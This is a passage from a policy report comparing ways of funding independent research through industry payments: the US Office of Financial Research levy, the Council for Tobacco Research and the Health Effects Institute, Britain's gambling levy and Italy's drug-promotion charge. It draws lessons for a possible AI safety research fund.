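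The Federal Reserve covered the first two years. Since then, under the U.S. Code, the money has come from large bank holding companies and from any other financial companies that the Fed supervises. Each pays twice a year:

fee = the company's assets × (the amount to raise ÷ all payers' assets)

The assessment covers the planned costs of the Office of Financial Research (OFR) and the Council, plus some FDIC expenses. The OFR's *Treasury's Assessment Program* lists every charge since 2012. In March 2026 the Treasury collected $23.7 million from companies with $21.3 trillion of assets, so a company with $1 trillion owed about $1.11 million for six months. In September 2024 it would have owed $3.33 million. Both amounts are tiny for a bank of that size, and banks of equal size pay the same regardless of how much risk they take.

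Because the total is set first, exempting some payers increases the charge for the rest. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for paying from $50 billion to $250 billion. Between the charges of September 2019 and March 2020, the payers' combined assets fell from $17.8 trillion to $14.3 trillion. The rate for the remaining payers rose by a third, although the total collected rose only 7%.

The OFR has stronger powers to obtain data than any outside AI researcher. It can require reports from any financial company, and under the U.S. Code its director can issue subpoenas that courts enforce. The director must first state in writing that the OFR needs the data, and must coordinate with the company's main regulator. The OFR can't publish confidential data, and it needs the Council's permission to share what it collects. But the director testifies to Congress every year, and no other official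 can demand to see that testimony beforehand.

These powers produced useful information, though slowly. Financial firms borrow trillions of dollars in the repo market, where borrowers hand over securities as collateral for loans that often last one night. In 2019, nine years after Congress created the office, the OFR began collecting data on the part of this market that uses a central clearing house. The New York Fed uses OFR data to calculate SOFR, a benchmark interest rate. Daily reporting on repos that firms arrange directly with each other, without central clearing, began only in December 2024. The OFR's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* puts that segment at roughly $5 trillion, the largest of the market's four parts and the only one for which regulators had lacked data on individual transactions. If an AI research body created in 2027 took as long as the OFR, it would get its first major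 dataset in 2036.

Kutler (2026), in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*, describes complaints that the OFR was using its data powers to exceed its authority and was creating privacy and cybersecurity risks, although it has never had a data breach. The asset management industry and its allies in Congress also attacked a 2013 OFR study that treated large asset managers as a possible threat to financial stability, according to *Right Wing Animus for Public Data* (2026) by Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the cuts.

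### Budget and staff

The OFR's spending has risen and fallen as presidents have changed. Kutler reports that its budget peaked at $94.9 million in fiscal 2016 and was $75.9 million two years later. The first Trump administration cut the staff from 210 to 152, then removed another 40 positions. The office grew again under President Biden, and the second Trump administration has cut it further than the first did, based on figures since 2021 from the OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*.

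| Fiscal year | Total spending | Research and Analysis Center | Staff (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5m | $8.7m | 111 |
| 2022 | $76.7m | $8.3m | 119 |
| 2023 | $98.9m | $13.6m | 134 |
| 2024 | $119.1m | $17.5m | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5m | $14.7m | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5m | $13.2m | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0m | $8.5m | 72 |

The 2025 staff figure does not show that the OFR shrank from 205 employees in January to 109 at the end of September, after 30% of the staff took offers to resign with several months' pay. In March 2026 it announced layoffs that would leave about 70. The 2026 budget includes about $23.5 million in one-time costs of shrinking, such as severance. Without those costs, it is about $62 million, the same as the plan for 2027 and roughly half of what the OFR spent in 2024.

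Little of the money pays for research in the narrow sense. In the 2027 plan, the Research and Analysis Center gets 14% of spending, about half the share for leadership and support services. The National Science Foundation had also used OFR money to fund a partnership with the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large network of academic economists. When the cuts came, the OFR listed savings from ending research partnerships and from travel and data contracts. It also closed a platform, launched in 2023, where the Council's member agencies could analyse data together.

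The Office of Financial Research still publishes some work. EconPapers lists at least seven posts on *The OFR Blog* for 2026, and the office's *Working Papers* include one from August 2026. The office also still updates its public monitors of hedge funds and money markets. But a working paper can appear a year or more after the research is done, so the full effect of losing more than half the staff may not show up until 2027 or later.

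It is harder to tell whether officials have suppressed findings. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the administration has worked to limit the publication of data and written products, and quotes an employee who says the administration does not want risks "being pointed out". The Treasury did not comment. The OFR says it has narrowed its work to "the Administration's three priorities", which are data collection, research and monitoring, but Congress had already assigned it all three.

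### Whether the levy protected the OFR

The levy did protect the OFR from Congress. Most federal agencies need Congress to approve their money every year, so a committee that dislikes an agency can quietly cut its funding. The OFR needs no annual appropriation. By law its money sits in a separate fund, does not count as government money, and is exempt from the White House budget office's practice of releasing agency funds in portions. Opponents in Congress have therefore had to seek legislation against it. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have abolished the OFR, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023. None became law.

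The OFR came closest to losing its funding in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have removed all of it, according to Risk.net's *Saved by the Byrd?* The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not go into that kind of bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass. More than 50 former officials and academics, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, signed a letter defending the office.

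Cruz argued that the OFR duplicated other agencies' work and that nobody was overseeing its fees. The duplication claim is doubtful, because regulators couldn't see $5 trillion of lending in detail until the OFR collected the data. The complaint about fees is more reasonable, because an agency that can bill companies without asking Congress each year avoids one of the ordinary democratic checks. A levy-funded AI research body would face the same objection.

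The levy did not protect the OFR from the Treasury. The Treasury Secretary sets the schedule of charges with the approval of the Council, which the Secretary chairs. The U.S. Code gives the OFR's director "sole discretion" over how to carry out the office's duties, but the director sets the budget in consultation with the Secretary, as the Council's chair. Since 2022 there has been no Senate-confirmed director to resist a cut. Lincoln Foran, who was serving as director when the OFR announced the 2026 layoffs, had recently joined the office.

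The OFR was not short of money. It ended fiscal 2025 with $74.2 million unspent, partly because companies pay in advance, and that was most of the following year's budget. Staff were told that the layoffs were necessary because the Treasury had decided to shrink the budget. The savings went to the large financial companies that pay the levy and did not reduce the federal deficit. The companies' half-yearly bill fell by about two thirds between September 2024 and March 2026.

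Levy funding also let the OFR recover quickly. Its spending rose by 69% between fiscal 2021 and 2024 without needing a vote in Congress. So the levy moved control of the budget from Congress to the executive, which expanded the office under one president and cut it under the next.

A bill that Representative Bill Foster introduced in January 2026 would change this by giving the director sole control over the OFR's budget and staffing, with legal minimums for both, according to Congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act*. The minimums would stop a hostile Treasury from emptying the office, but a president could still appoint a director who avoids awkward subjects, and the office could meet its staffing minimum without publishing anything important.

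A legislature designing an AI levy could also fix the rate in law instead of recalculating it from the budget. Under the OFR's formula, companies pay a dollar less for each dollar officials cut, so they gain when the research shrinks. With a fixed rate and earmarked proceeds, they would owe the same amount whatever the budget. Officials could still refuse to spend the money, but it would accumulate in a public account where anyone could see it.

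## Industry money and independent science: the Council for Tobacco Research and the Health Effects Institute

Banks pay for the Office of Financial Research, but no bank chooses what it studies. From 1954 to 1998, American cigarette companies chose the subjects of research they funded through the Council for Tobacco Research, which they presented to the public as independent. The Council is the standard warning about industry-funded science, and the usual counterexample is the Health Effects Institute, which car and engine makers have helped fund since 1980. Companies paid into both voluntarily, so neither was a levy, but a levy would face the same problem of who chooses the research.

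### The Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953 the heads of the six largest American cigarette makers met secretly at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth*. At least five published studies had by then linked smoking to lung cancer. The next month the companies ran a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which promised money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, would distribute the money.

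The Council's rules were respectable on paper. Clarence Cook Little, a well-known cancer researcher, became its scientific director, and a board of outside scientists chose the grants. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* reproduces a statement in which the Council promised grantees "complete scientific freedom". Universities took the money willingly. The Minnesota Daily reported in 1998 that the University of Minnesota had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the Council since 1956. The Council spent roughly $300 million on research over its lifetime.

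Much of the Council's money paid for real science. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers whom the Council was funding in 1989 and found that the vast majority thought smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. But a great deal of the money went to basic biology, such as how cells turn cancerous or how the immune system works, and good research on these subjects need not examine smoking at all. The companies could then cite the grants as proof that they were investigating the health effects of smoking, and use the many open questions in cancer biology to argue that those effects were still unknown.

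In an internal 1972 memo quoted on SourceWatch, a public relations specialist at the tobacco industry's lobby group described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The strategy also included encouraging objective research. Judge Gladys Kessler, who ruled in 2006 that the companies had defrauded the public for decades, called their research body a "sophisticated public relations apparatus".

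The Council also funded "special projects", which bypassed its scientific board. According to the findings that the Justice Department (2003) asked Kessler to adopt, lawyers recommended these projects to the companies, which approved them. The department discussed the projects alongside the industry's efforts to develop expert witnesses. In 1995, Lisa Bero and colleagues studied internal papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, and similarly found that lawyers had helped choose outside research for its value in generating good publicity and drawing attention away from smoking as a health danger. Kessler concluded that the industry's lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*).

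Scientists could also face pressure over what they published. Freddy Homburger, whose laboratory exposed hamsters to smoke in the early 1970s, later testified that the Council had pressed him not to describe the growths he found as cancer and had told him his funding depended on it. The Council had moved his project from a grant to a contract, which gave it a say over publication that it did not have with ordinary grants.

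Minnesota sued the Council alongside the cigarette makers, and in early 1998 the Council suspended all funding while the companies negotiated a national settlement with Congress that would have disbanded it. After that deal collapsed, the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states in November 1998. It required them to close both the Council and their lobby group, and to pay for an anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative, whose directors they do not appoint. So the states were willing to let tobacco money pay for public health work but objected to the companies controlling it.

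### How much sponsorship shifts findings

It would be unfair to judge every sponsor by the tobacco case, which is extreme, but researchers have measured the effect of industry money in several fields.

The largest effect comes from tobacco itself. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88 times as high for reviews with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). The interval is wide because only two industry-linked reviews did not reach it. The study can't show whether the companies changed authors' minds or hired people who already agreed with them. The distinction may not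 matter much when designing a fund, because a sponsor that can choose its researchers can get the same result either way.

The effect of industry funding on research is smaller in medicine, and the evidence is better. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

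| Outcome in the Cochrane review | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to mean much. The bottom row shows that sponsored authors were more likely to draw conclusions their own data did not support.

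In the review, the sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were more often blinded, meaning that patients and doctors didn't know who was getting which treatment. So the bias probably comes in at points those measures miss. A company can test its drug against a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. An AI developer could do something similar by funding careful work on a failure it has already fixed, and an auditor who checked only the methods would find nothing wrong.

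A review by Anke Huss and colleagues (2007) of 59 experiments on the health effects of mobile phone use is more relevant to pools that mix public and private money. About 33% of the studies paid for by industry alone reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with about 80% of those paid for by public agencies or charities. The share for studies with mixed funding was about 70%, close to that for public funding. But only 14 studies had mixed funding, and a significant effect is not necessarily a real one, so the result is suggestive at best.

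### How the Health Effects Institute works

Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has barred car makers from using emission controls that create an unreasonable health risk, and manufacturers must show that theirs don't. For this they needed health research that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would not dismiss as self-serving. To produce it, the EPA and the industry together chartered the Health Effects Institute in 1980. The first chair of its board was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

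The two sides have typically each paid half of the core budget. Twenty-four car and engine makers contributed in 1986, when GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined the Institute's structure, credibility and cost at the request of Congress. By 2000, 28 did. New directors need approval from the sponsors on both sides, as the Health Effects Institute noted when it announced two in 2020, so neither side can choose the board alone.

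HigherGov, which republishes federal award records, describes how the Institute funds studies. The Institute consults the EPA, the companies and others on a five-year plan, then invites applications on its topics. Outside scientists score the applications. A Research Committee of academics chooses among them and oversees the work. The board reviews the whole selection process before giving final approval.

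The finished study goes to a different set of academics, the Review Committee, which has its own members and chair. A committee that picked a study has some reason to defend it, but the Review Committee plays no part in choosing projects. It arranges peer review and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which the Institute prints in the same volume as the researchers' report, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Research Reports*.

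The Institute promises to publish a report on every study it funds, so neither a sponsor nor a disappointed researcher can quietly drop a result. Each report also includes criticism of the study, which makes a weak study harder to oversell. According to its *About HEI*, the Institute has funded more than 390 projects and published over 275 reports.

### Rechecking the Six Cities study

The hardest test of this system came in 1997, over two studies that the Institute had not chosen. In the Harvard Six Cities study, Douglas Dockery and colleagues had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least. Arden Pope and colleagues had used an American Cancer Society survey of 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found that death rates were 17% higher in the cities with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the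 least. Because the second study covered a wider range of pollution, the results are easier to compare for the same increase of 10 micrograms per cubic metre, which corresponds to death rates roughly 13% higher in the first study and 7% higher in the second.

The EPA relied on studies by Harvard and the American Cancer Society when it set a new limit on fine particles in 1997. Members of Congress and industry representatives demanded the raw data, and the EPA urged Harvard and the Cancer Society to let other analysts see it, but both had promised participants confidentiality. In April 1997 a Harvard dean, James Ware, wrote to the president of the Health Effects Institute, offering full access if the Institute would organise an independent recheck. The Cancer Society then did the same.

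The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute then organized the review. The board appointed a nine-member Expert Panel and refused anyone who had worked on either study. It did not automatically rule out scientists who had taken a public position on the new limit, which would have excluded many people who understood the subject. An Advisory Board with members from industry, government, universities and campaign groups commented on the plan. Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel checked them for advocacy on the limit and for close ties to the original researchers, then chose a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

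All parties signed a written agreement on data access in March 1998. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team had to work in a dedicated secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies at the end. In exchange, it could publish its methods and results in full. The original researchers could answer questions and publish comments on the findings, but they had no veto. These terms are better than those outside researchers usually get from AI companies, which may ask to see a paper before it is published.

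The work had two parts. First, auditors compared a sample of the data with the original records. They found a few errors in how the studies had coded or included people, and correcting them made no material difference. They couldn't audit the Cancer Society study's pollution data, so Krewski's team built its own set from historical measurements and got essentially the same results. The team also reran the original calculations:

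| Extra risk of death, most against least polluted city | Original study | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% |

In the second part, the team tested whether the finding held up after adjusting for personal factors the first analyses had left out, such as exercise and marital status, and then for city factors, such as income and the number of hospital beds. Most of these adjustments changed the result little. In the Six Cities data, adjusting for the general fall in pollution during the study reduced the effect substantially, but it remained statistically significant.

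The link tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school. Neighbouring cities resemble one another in both pollution and death rates, and correcting for that weakened the link. Adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, to the calculation weakened it further, and sulphur dioxide was itself linked to deaths. Krewski's team concluded that more than one part of the pollution mix might be responsible. The review panel agreed and added that no single study of this kind can establish cause.

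A regulator could conclude from this that the evidence for the new limit had held up, and a car maker could conclude that fine particles might not be the only cause of the harm. I think credible results on disputed questions often give each side some support. If the Institute had reported only the confirmation, or only the doubts, one side would have had good reason to stop trusting it.

### What critics have said

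Opponents of the EPA's limits said the recheck was not independent because the EPA helped fund the Institute. Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* describes the agency as resisting requests for the data and then giving it to a body it funds. But Harvard and the Cancer Society held the data and approached the Institute themselves, and companies that would bear some of the cost of the new limit paid the Institute about as much as the EPA did.

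A second complaint in that dispute is fairer. Krewski's team had to give up its copies of the data, so other analysts could not rerun the reanalysis. The Institute responded at the time by publishing every method and result and keeping confidential only what could identify participants. The EPA later proposed a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data were not public, and the Institute filed a formal response. A federal court threw out the final rule in 2021. Harvard researchers have since reaffirmed the original finding, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

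The opposite worry is that companies which help to set the agenda will steer it away from awkward subjects. The sponsors do have a say, since the grant record describes the Institute's main objective as meeting research needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". As a safeguard, academics pick the studies, and some of the results have been unwelcome to car makers. In 2010 an Institute review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes asthma worse in children. In 2025 researchers funded by the Institute found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against congestion had done little (Health Effects Institute, *HEI Annual Report 2025*, 2025). The agenda could still have gaps, because if the EPA and the car makers both preferred to avoid a question, nobody involved in setting the agenda would have a strong reason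 to raise it.

Rechecks of AI safety claims would also need to be faster. The EPA set its limit in 1997 and the reanalysis came out in July 2000, in time for the agency's next decision, due in 2002. A three-year recheck of an AI company's safety claims would be about models the company had long since replaced.

### Which rules made the difference

The Council for Tobacco Research had an advisory board of real scientists, so having one is clearly not enough.

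| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Cigarette companies | The EPA and vehicle and engine makers, typically half each |
| Who controlled it | The companies | A board whose new members both sides approve |
| Who chose the projects | Scientists for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects | Committees of outside scientists, with final approval by the board |
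| Who judged the results | Journals, if the researcher submitted the work | A separate Review Committee |
| Publication | Up to the researcher, with a Council say in at least one contract | A report on every funded study |

I would put most weight on two rows. At the Institute, outside scientists choose who does the research, even for a special job such as the Six Cities recheck, whereas the tobacco companies could bypass the scientists on work they cared about. The Institute also publishes every study with an independent assessment, which limits what a sponsor could gain by influencing the choice of researchers. Neither rule needs public money, so a pool paid for entirely by AI companies could adopt both now.

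The EPA's half of the funding probably matters most because it affects who controls the board. The EPA and the car makers want different things from the science, so a director whom both accept is unlikely to be controlled by either. If all the money came from one kind of sponsor, no opposing sponsor could object to a director, unless the law gave someone else that role. Public money also brings federal audits, which are one reason outsiders can follow the Institute's finances.

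A less flattering explanation is that the two industries had different motives. The cigarette companies needed doubt about a harm that scientists had already largely established, and a credible institute would have hurt them. The car makers faced a regulator that was going to act anyway, under a law that made them show their emission controls were safe, so they needed research that the regulator would believe. If that is the reason, an AI research pool would work best where developers have to show their products are safe before they can sell them. Two cases are too few to tell whether the rules, the public money or the motive mattered most. My guess is that the motive got the car makers to accept the rules, and that the rules have mattered more since then.

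Rules also have to outlast the people who run the fund, because administrators can change, as the AI Safety Fund's did.

### The shrinking public half

The EPA gave the Institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Its current grant is $15 million for the five years from September 2025, a fall from about $5 million a year to $3 million before adjusting for inflation.

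The table combines tax filings from ProPublica's *Health Effects Institute* and OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Health Effects Institute* (2026) with federal audits listed in ProcurementExpress' *Health Effects Institute* and *Audit 379806*.

| Year to June | Total spending | Spending from federal awards | Research grants paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $13.1m | $5.74m | $3.19m |
| 2023 | $15.4m | $6.00m | $4.38m |
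| 2024 | $15.2m | $4.30m | $4.81m |
| 2025 | not available | $1.90m | $5.75m |

Federal money covered about 44% of spending in 2022 and 28% in 2024. These percentages understate the public share of the core budget, because total spending includes programmes on oil and gas and on air pollution abroad, which have other sponsors. The 2025 figure also exaggerates the fall, because that year ended two months before the new grant began. Even so, the federal share clearly fell. The Institute kept increasing its research grant payments while its federal money shrank, and it ran deficits in 2023 and 2024, with a $2.2 million deficit in 2024.

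Private support may be shrinking too. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 vehicle and engine makers, but its 2025 annual report lists only 19. Those missing include Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and the truck maker PACCAR. One of the lists may be out of date. Even so, a company can leave a voluntary funding pool whenever it likes, and a levy would remove that option.

The Institute is now looking for more funders. Its programmes abroad already get money from the World Bank, UNICEF and philanthropic foundations. On its web page, the Institute used to describe its support from government and industry as "balanced funding", and it now calls it "joint funding".

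The federal record of the new grant lists it under three EPA goals: clean air, land and water; restoring "American energy dominance"; and bringing back car industry jobs. These goals apply to the whole agency and don't determine what the Research Committee funds. But they show that the public sponsor has its own politics, which change with the administration, much as they did at the Office of Financial Research.

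A lawmaker copying this model for AI would have to decide what happens to the companies' payments when the government cuts its own. If the law only required companies to match public money, a hostile administration could halve the whole budget by halving the government's contribution. A payment or levy rate fixed in law would avoid that, but the industry's share of the budget would then rise with every government cut. That would matter less if the companies had no say in choosing the board.

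## Levies set by law: gambling in Britain and medicines in Italy

Since April 2025, British bookmakers have had to pay a levy, set by law, that funds research on gambling harm. Car makers, by contrast, can opt out of funding the Health Effects Institute. An Italian law of 2003 imposes a similar levy on drug companies that promote their products. In both countries, public bodies decide which researchers get the money.

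### Gifts to GambleAware

Before the levy, the Gambling Commission, which regulates British gambling companies, required every operator to contribute each year to research, prevention or treatment as a condition of its licence. The Commission had no power to set the amount, so operators chose how much to give. Many did not pay their fair share, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), which explained the department's plans for a levy. The four largest companies gave the vast majority of the money.

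Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that funded research and a national network of treatment services. In the last year before the levy, GambleAware received just over £24 million from operators, its lowest total since 2021, Public Gaming reported.

Critics thought the money shaped the research. Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, argued in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) that the industry was comfortable with studies that traced harm to gamblers' own traits, such as their brains or backgrounds, but much less keen on studies of advertising and addictive products. The Council for Tobacco Research had similarly put much of its money into basic biology.

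DCMS more cautiously described only a perception that the industry influenced where the money went. But even a perception can deter researchers. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, told Times Higher Education that good colleagues would never go near gambling research because of the risk to their reputations.

### How the levy works

The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they did not use it until *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025*, which came into force on 6 April 2025. A company owes its rate multiplied by its gross gambling yield for the previous year, meaning the stakes it took minus the winnings it paid out. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, lists the rates.

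| Type of operator | Rate | Bill on a yield of £50m |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% | £550,000 |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% | £250,000 |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres, bookmakers at racecourses | 0.2% | £100,000 |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% | £50,000 |

The National Lottery, which has its own legislation and already contributes to similar causes, pays no levy. DCMS based the rates on how closely each type of gambling is linked to harm and on the higher fixed costs in some parts of the industry. The levy therefore accounts for risk only crudely, by type of gambling. An online casino that protects its customers well pays the same rate as a careless rival, whereas the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation would charge a careless bank more. The advantage is that the Gambling Commission can calculate the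 bill from a company's licence and yield alone, without having to rate companies and defend the ratings.

In the 2023 consultation, 60% of public health and treatment providers who answered the question agreed with this way of charging, against 24% of industry respondents. One industry complaint was that companies with several licences would pay twice on the same business. A levy on AI revenue would raise the same problem. If a travel agency pays a developer to use its model and then sells a chatbot service built on it, a levy on both companies' revenue would count some of the money twice.

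### What the levy raised

DCMS had expected the levy to raise £90–100 million a year. In December 2025 ministers told Parliament that it had raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary records. Because the regulations fix the rates, the extra money went to the levy's purposes. Under the Office of Financial Research's formula, where officials set the total first, it would have reduced the companies' bills.

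The final figure may be lower. The Gambling Commission has since said that the levy applies to income from customers physically in Great Britain, and that it would cancel invoices for activities the levy does not cover.

Gambling operators have mostly stopped donating, so the lost donations give a rough measure of crowding out. If the levy raised £120 million and GambleAware lost £24 million, donations fell by 20 pence per pound of levy, or c = 0.2 in the example of the hypothetical AI developer. GamCare, the charity that runs the national gambling helpline, had also been receiving £7.5 million from the industry, and losing all of it would raise c to about 0.26. Neither figure includes operators' own spending on customer protection, which is the closer parallel to an AI company's spending on its in-house safety team.

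A gambling company that breaks the rules may agree to pay a settlement. Now that the levy exists, the regulator has decided after a consultation to redirect these payments to the fund that receives general taxes (Gambling Commission, *Consolidated Fund to receive regulatory settlement money*, 2026). It wanted to avoid duplicating work that the levy funds. If an AI levy were introduced, a finance ministry could likewise redirect public research grants if it decided that safety research now had its own income.

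### Who divides the money

Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, which is £24 million of a £120 million total. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, and a small part to the Gambling Commission for studies that help it regulate. NHS England leads on treatment in England, and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health ministry, leads on prevention. The Scottish and Welsh governments handle both in their own countries.

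Parliament did not fix those shares. The 2005 Act limits what the levy can pay for, but DCMS acknowledged that the regulations do not specify how to divide the money. Ministers could therefore cut the research share without changing the law, as long as they spent the money on the levy's purposes. The Treasury and DCMS must approve the distribution, and a board of officials from several departments, Scotland and Wales monitors the system. The first formal review is due by 2030. A hostile minister would find it hard to reduce what companies pay without anyone noticing, but could much more easily defend moving money from a study of gambling advertising to a treatment clinic.

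### The first research calls

UKRI's programme has £20–25 million a year until 2030. By August 2026, UKRI had completed three calls for proposals and had two more open.

| Call | Money available | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence centre | £10m at first | The University of Glasgow leads it with three other universities |
| Rapid reviews of existing evidence | £1.5m, up to £50,000 each | 32 awards |
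| Partnerships with services and charities | Up to £50m over five years | 19 awards in the first of two phases |
| Video games and gambling | Not listed | Open |
| Research grants | Not listed | Open |

The centre and the partnerships launched together as a network in May 2026, according to the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre*. That was 13 months after the levy began. The partnerships' first phase pays only for building teams and surveying the evidence, so most of their £50 million is still to come. If UKRI spends the full £50 million on the partnerships and nothing more on the centre, the three completed calls will account for about £62 million of the £100–125 million it expects over five years.

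The first call, published in June 2025, caused a row. It made partnerships with organisations outside universities "essential" and listed industry as one kind of partner. Prochaska complained that the conflict-of-interest policy could have been written by the gambling industry. By 19 August, UKRI had changed the call's details seven times. It said it had never required researchers to work with gambling companies and would allow such work only for limited periods and specific purposes. In a later call, UKRI barred companies that pay the levy from hosting awards or receiving any of the money.

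The projects UKRI later funded suggest that Prochaska's fear was only partly justified. Some of the 32 reviews focus on gamblers themselves, covering sleep, neurodivergence or menstrual change. Others cover sports sponsorship, marketing restrictions and the commercial causes of harm, which operators have less reason to welcome.

Some academics wanted UKRI to go further and impose a ban of at least three years on anyone who had taken money from GambleAware or similar bodies. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist who had called for a levy in 2014, said a gap of five years was good practice. McAlaney replied that almost all established gambling researchers in Britain had received GambleAware money, so a ban would shut them out. Both sides have a point. The levy changed who pays researchers from 2025 onwards, but the people qualified to apply had built their careers under the old system, and the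 field, like AI safety, is so small that UKRI could not easily have replaced them.

The levy doesn't give researchers access to operators' data on their customers. UKRI lists better access to data among its aims, but a researcher who needs records of individual bets may have to ask the company that holds them, and that contact then comes under UKRI's scrutiny. An AI levy would likewise pay for research without giving researchers access to what the companies hold.

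### The handover

GambleAware announced in July 2025 that its work would pass to the new public bodies, and it closed in March 2026. In the meantime, the government used part of the levy to keep the old system running, including up to £11 million for GambleAware. The change was still hard on charities. In England, OHID told applicants whether they had won prevention money 13 days before the new funding period began, according to SBC News' *UK charity GLEN raises concerns over switch to government-backed bodies* (2026). GLEN, a network of people with direct experience of gambling harm, called it "needlessly reckless" to make existing services compete for funding during the transition. The network wanted to keep those services at their current level while officials assessed what people needed.

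DCMS saw the risk of a funding gap and quickly set up a transition fund, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). The fund offered charities up to three months of their old funding from 1 April 2026, but only if they had bid for levy money and lost. Applications closed on 30 April, a month into the period the fund covered. NHS England also took over treatment on 1 April, and on its *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* page, written after that date, it was still promising news of the 2026–27 awards "in the coming weeks". It expects local health boards to take over commissioning from April 2027, so some charities face a second handover within a year.

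OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) reports that the prevention round awarded £25.4 million over two years to 33 organisations. Winners had to promise not to take money directly from the industry after 1 April 2026. GamCare won the largest award, £4 million, and the three largest made up 39% of the total. LabourList's opinion piece *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) objected that officials had readily approved charities with healthy reserves from years of industry funding, while rejecting newer, independent ones without explaining why. OHID said its process was fair and transparent. By November, seven more groups had joined the list, according to Tupikova's *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (2026).

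LabourList's complaint points to a problem for any new levy. Grant officers must protect public money, so they look for applicants with audited accounts, reserves and a track record, and these are often the organisations that the industry supported. A body that allocated an AI levy by the same criteria would probably favour researchers whom the developers had already funded.

GamCare built up a £16 million buffer as its industry donations fell 44% to £4.2 million, and it linked its larger reserves to doubts about future levy funding, according to SBC News (2026). The levy had made total funding more predictable, but individual charities still could not predict their shares.

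### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Italy's levy is much older than Britain's. Since 2003, Italian law has required drug companies to pay 5% of what they spend on promoting medicines into a national fund, and a 2021 law on rare diseases added another 2%. According to *Self-certification and 7% contribution*, a notice from the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), companies declare the previous year's promotional spending themselves, leave out staff costs, and pay by 30 April. A hypothetical company that spent €30 million on promotion, €20 million of it on staff, would owe 7% of the remaining €10 million, or €700,000. Because the sales representatives who visit doctors are staff, a company that moved money from conferences to representatives would pay less without promoting any less.

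Part of the fund pays for independent trials that companies have little reason to run, such as head-to-head comparisons of existing drugs and studies of treatments for rare diseases, according to AIFA's *Independent clinical research*. The Cochrane review found bias in company-sponsored trials, so a health service has good reason to want independent comparisons. Another part pays for individual patients to get medicines early, and *Early access programs for medicines* counted 1,805 applications for this. Research must therefore share the money with identifiable patients who need treatment now and are hard to turn down.

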